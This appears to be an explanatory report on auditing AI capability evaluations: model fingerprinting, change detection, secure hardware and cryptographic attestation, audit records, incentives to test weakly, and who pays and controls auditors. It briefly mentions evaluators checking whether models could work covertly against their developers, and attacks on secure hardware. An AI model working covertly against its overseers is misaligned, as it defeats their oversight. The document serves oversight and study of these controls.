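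Zhang and colleagues also audited three unofficial resellers, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get it. Eleven of 24 model services failed the fingerprint test. In one jailbreak test, Gemini 2.5 Flash got a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google's own service and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a safety researcher who used a reseller would have understated the risk. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know the resellers' intent, and they did not contact the resellers during the audit in case doing so changed the resellers' behaviour. The audit covered only resellers, so it doesn't show whether developers themselves substitute models.

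Auditors also need to know when a model changes after its test. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to respond with either of two first words. A tiny change in the weights usually makes one of them more likely. They checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight, one of which the provider had announced in a public changelog. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per service per year. They found suitable prompts for only 78% of the 131 services they tried.

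*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method from the same group that can detect a single step of further training. The method needs the probabilities the model assigned to its words, which many companies withhold from customers but could give to an auditor. For AI agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model chooses rather than the text it writes.

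If a developer must retest after significant changes, a regulator could use these checks to detect that something had changed, and the developer would then have to explain what.

### Binding a score to a model

Comparing two models' answers gives only statistical evidence of whether they are the same model. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can tie an evaluation score to exact weights, identified by a hash or similar code.

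A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that the machine's operator cannot read or alter, and that can sign a statement of what it ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a test around one:

1. The auditor loads encrypted questions and scoring code, and the developer loads encrypted weights.
2. The sealed environment computes hashes of all three, runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes to the score.
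3. It publishes the statement in a public log.
4. When a customer later uses the model in the same kind of environment, the hardware refuses to run weights whose hash differs from the tested one.

The developer never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the weights, so they don't have to trust each other with secrets, but they do have to trust the company that made the hardware.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was expensive because it ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the sealed environment and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Newer graphics chips have their own secure mode. Cai and colleagues found that it reduced output by less than 3% on one chip handling 64 requests at once, and by about 15% with a single request. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance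 on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports losses of 1–3% on a later chip with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this business, so an independent measurement would be useful, but their results agree with those of Cai and colleagues.

Adoption is the larger obstacle. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock lets customers verify through its interface that a model is running on secure hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that a proof that the trained, tested and deployed models are the same was one to four years away. Secure hardware can also be compromised. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two practical attacks, disclosed in 2025, that require physical access to the machine. A developer with its own data centre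 has that access, so an auditor would do better to run the test on machines the developer doesn't control.

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware maker. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then proves that a given answer came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof within seconds, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a time of 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 2,048-token prompt through a model with 13 billion weights. One pass yields one token, enough for the letter of a multiple-choice answer. At that rate, proving the answers to 400 such questions would take nearly four days on one chip.

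Long answers are harder to prove. One system that proves whole answers handles 86 to 174 tokens a minute, but only for models with fewer than 300 million parameters. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. This would be a large advance, but they note that the claim comes from a blog post that was not peer reviewed.

Frontier models are probably much larger, although developers rarely publish their size. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that committing to a model's weights takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, committing to a trillion-parameter model would take about a day and a half, before the first proof. Proving time grows more slowly than model size, rising from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token input as the model becomes 104 times larger, but these figures cover only part of the computation.

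Weaker guarantees take far less time to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces some of the cryptography with assumptions about how neural networks behave. For a 7-billion-parameter model, its method commits to a computation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof takes 388 seconds. For now, secure hardware is the practical choice for testing a large model at length, and full proofs suit short spot checks.

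Neither method can show that the test was broad enough. If the developer leaves a search tool out of the test, the hardware will still correctly certify the resulting score. A signed score also does not show how many unsigned runs the developer made first.

### Records that expose a narrow test

An auditor needs the developer's records to answer those questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of audit. Even the lowest, which takes a few weeks to a few months, lets auditors query several checkpoints, switch the safety filters on and off, read records of decisions and interview staff. The second level takes months and adds some continuous monitoring and extensive internal documents, such as the developer's unredacted arguments that a model is safe.

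| Record | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Every checkpoint, with its hash and the checkpoint it came from | A tested version that differs from the release; linked training runs |
| Every evaluation run, including abandoned ones | Selection of the lowest score |
| Prompts, tools, attempts and time allowed in each run | Weak elicitation |
| Safeguard settings in tests and for each group of customers | A filter that only the tested version had |
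| Internal users and the permissions they gave the model | Use beyond the declared deployment |
| Changes after the test | An out-of-date result |
| Minutes and messages about the threshold | What decision-makers knew, and their reasons |

A hypothetical system card reports a score of 44 on a test with a threshold of 50. The auditor checks the hash of the tested model and finds that it matches a checkpoint from 3 March, but the company released a later one on 24 March. The evaluation log lists six runs of the March 3 checkpoint. Four finished, with scores of 44, 47, 48 and 49, and staff stopped the other two early, citing a "network fault". The settings file shows that every run had an input filter on and the search tool off. However, business customers can turn the filter off, and the product has had search since April. The list of internal users includes 300 engineers whose version has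 no filter.

The auditor then repeats the test, adding one change at a time.

| Configuration | Score |
|---|---|
| Published run | 44 |
| Average of the four finished runs | 47 |
| Released checkpoint | 49 |
| Released checkpoint, filter off | 54 |
| Released checkpoint, filter off, search on | 58 |

The model crosses the threshold at the fourth line, in a configuration that business customers and 300 employees already use. This is enough to trigger the duty, but it does not establish that anyone meant to avoid the duty. The last record in the earlier table may help the auditor determine intent. If messages from March show that the search tool did not yet exist, the omission was innocent, though the company should have retested in April. If the minutes show that the safety committee received only the score of 44, the auditor would ask who chose that score and why.

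A developer can also leave runs out of its log, as Celotex left thermal measurements undeclared. Auditors can check for this by comparing the log with records that the company keeps for other reasons, such as computing bills and job schedules. If a full run takes 500 chip-hours, the six logged runs account for at most 3,000. If the schedule shows 5,000 chip-hours of testing on that checkpoint, the equivalent of four full runs is unexplained. The extra time may have gone to something innocent, such as a different test, and the staff who booked it can explain its use. A developer could also send a regulator a hash of the log every evening, so that the regulator could detect any later deletion.

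### Why a developer may prefer not to look

Access to records doesn't help if the developer never ran the test that would have revealed a problem. Rules that impose a duty only after a high score give developers a reason not to run such tests. Holden Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic's old policy created this pressure.

Suppose a thorough test costs $2 million, and the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that it will show the model is over the threshold. If it does, safeguards and delay will cost $100 million. A weak test costs $500,000 and always gives a low score. The table shows the expected cost of each choice, in millions of dollars, under the usual rule and under one that treats the model as over the threshold until the developer shows otherwise.

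| Choice | Duty only after a high score | Duty unless shown to be below |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough test | 2 + 0.3 × 100 = 32 | 2 + 0.3 × 100 = 32 |
| No test | 0 | 100 |
| Weak test | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the usual rule, not testing saves $32 million. A fine could in theory cancel that saving, but if the authorities catch one in ten developers that skip the test with a model over the threshold, it would have to be about $1.07 billion (0.3 × 0.1 × $1,070 million ≈ $32 million). New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. These figures leave out lawsuits, reputation and the developer's own wish to avoid causing harm, which all favour testing, and competition, which pushes developers to move faster.

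The presumption that an untested model exceeds the threshold gives developers a strong reason to run a thorough test rather than none. But it gives them an even stronger reason to run a weak test, because a low score now removes a duty. The presumption therefore works only if the rule specifies what counts as showing that a model is below the threshold, including the tools, effort and time required, and someone other than the developer judges whether the test met that standard.

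The presumption has other drawbacks. A company with a harmless small model would have to pay $2 million to prove that it is harmless, so the presumption should apply only to models above some cheap first filter. The EU's compute threshold already works roughly like this. Also, no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. If the rule required certainty, every model would permanently be treated as over the threshold, and developers would again have no reason to test. OpenAI voluntarily applied a version of the presumption when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence, though OpenAI also judged when the evidence was good enough.

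### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Someone independent has to do the judging, and an experiment in India measured how much independence matters. In Gujarat, certain polluting factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories.

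For two years, those factories each got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers revisited a random sample of the factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, reported readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% exceeded it in repeat measurements. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction that came mainly from the dirtiest plants.

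The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or the accuracy bonus. An AI regulator that copied only one of these changes might see much less improvement. Emissions are also easier to remeasure than a model's ability to help an attacker. The easiest parts of an AI audit to repeat are factual checks, such as whether the hashes match, how many runs the log contains and what the released model scores on the same test.

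The cleaner air also depended on a regulator that could punish factories once it received honest reports. An AI auditor who reports to the developer, or to a public with no power over the developer, has less effect.

### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match him. Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. It named Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, as the first. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories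 they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. Assessors get access to checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and staff, as each evaluation requires. This covers much of the list of records above. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. That work concerns behaviour gaps more than scope gaps. Apollo will assess four claims, but none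 of them is that a capability score came from the right model version, tools and effort.

The voluntary White House accord of 29 September commits six companies to working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The federal government also has a voluntary, confidential framework for testing frontier models up to 30 days before release, and Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra under it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or say who took part. The White House did not respond to CBS's requests for comment.

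State law adds little so far. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but they will only check whether a company follows its own plan. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public be able to report their misconduct. Such a register would help expose bad auditors, but companies could still choose and pay their own auditors.

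The September promises led to named evaluators and signed agreements within about two months, but developers still choose who examines them, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. If every large developer contributed to a central fund that paid auditors, no single company could withhold the money. Random assignment is harder because so few organisations can do the work, but a regulator could randomly assign a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the first one's tests, much as engineers did in Gujarat.

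### What auditors may publish

Developers have real reasons to limit what auditors can access and publish. Giving an auditor access to model weights creates another way for the weights to be stolen, and a detailed account of how a safeguard failed can help attackers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes another worry, that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion in October included having staff observe evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The second measure would protect secrets but reduce the number of evaluators available, who are already scarce.

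Two of Reuters' sources said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports on 5 October, after both had promised independence. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over whole reports, that it redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

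Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish information learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

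That last condition makes it important that staff are willing to talk, and a dispute in October may have made them more cautious. OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One said former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but an auditor who relies on interviews needs a rule, agreed in advance, on what staff may disclose.

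Trade secrets and safety evidence often overlap. For example, the number of operations used to train a model is commercially sensitive, but it also determines whether the model crosses a compute threshold. In such cases, an auditor could publish the conclusion and give the full evidence to a regulator in confidence. The FDA similarly holds fuller records of drug trials than the public can see.
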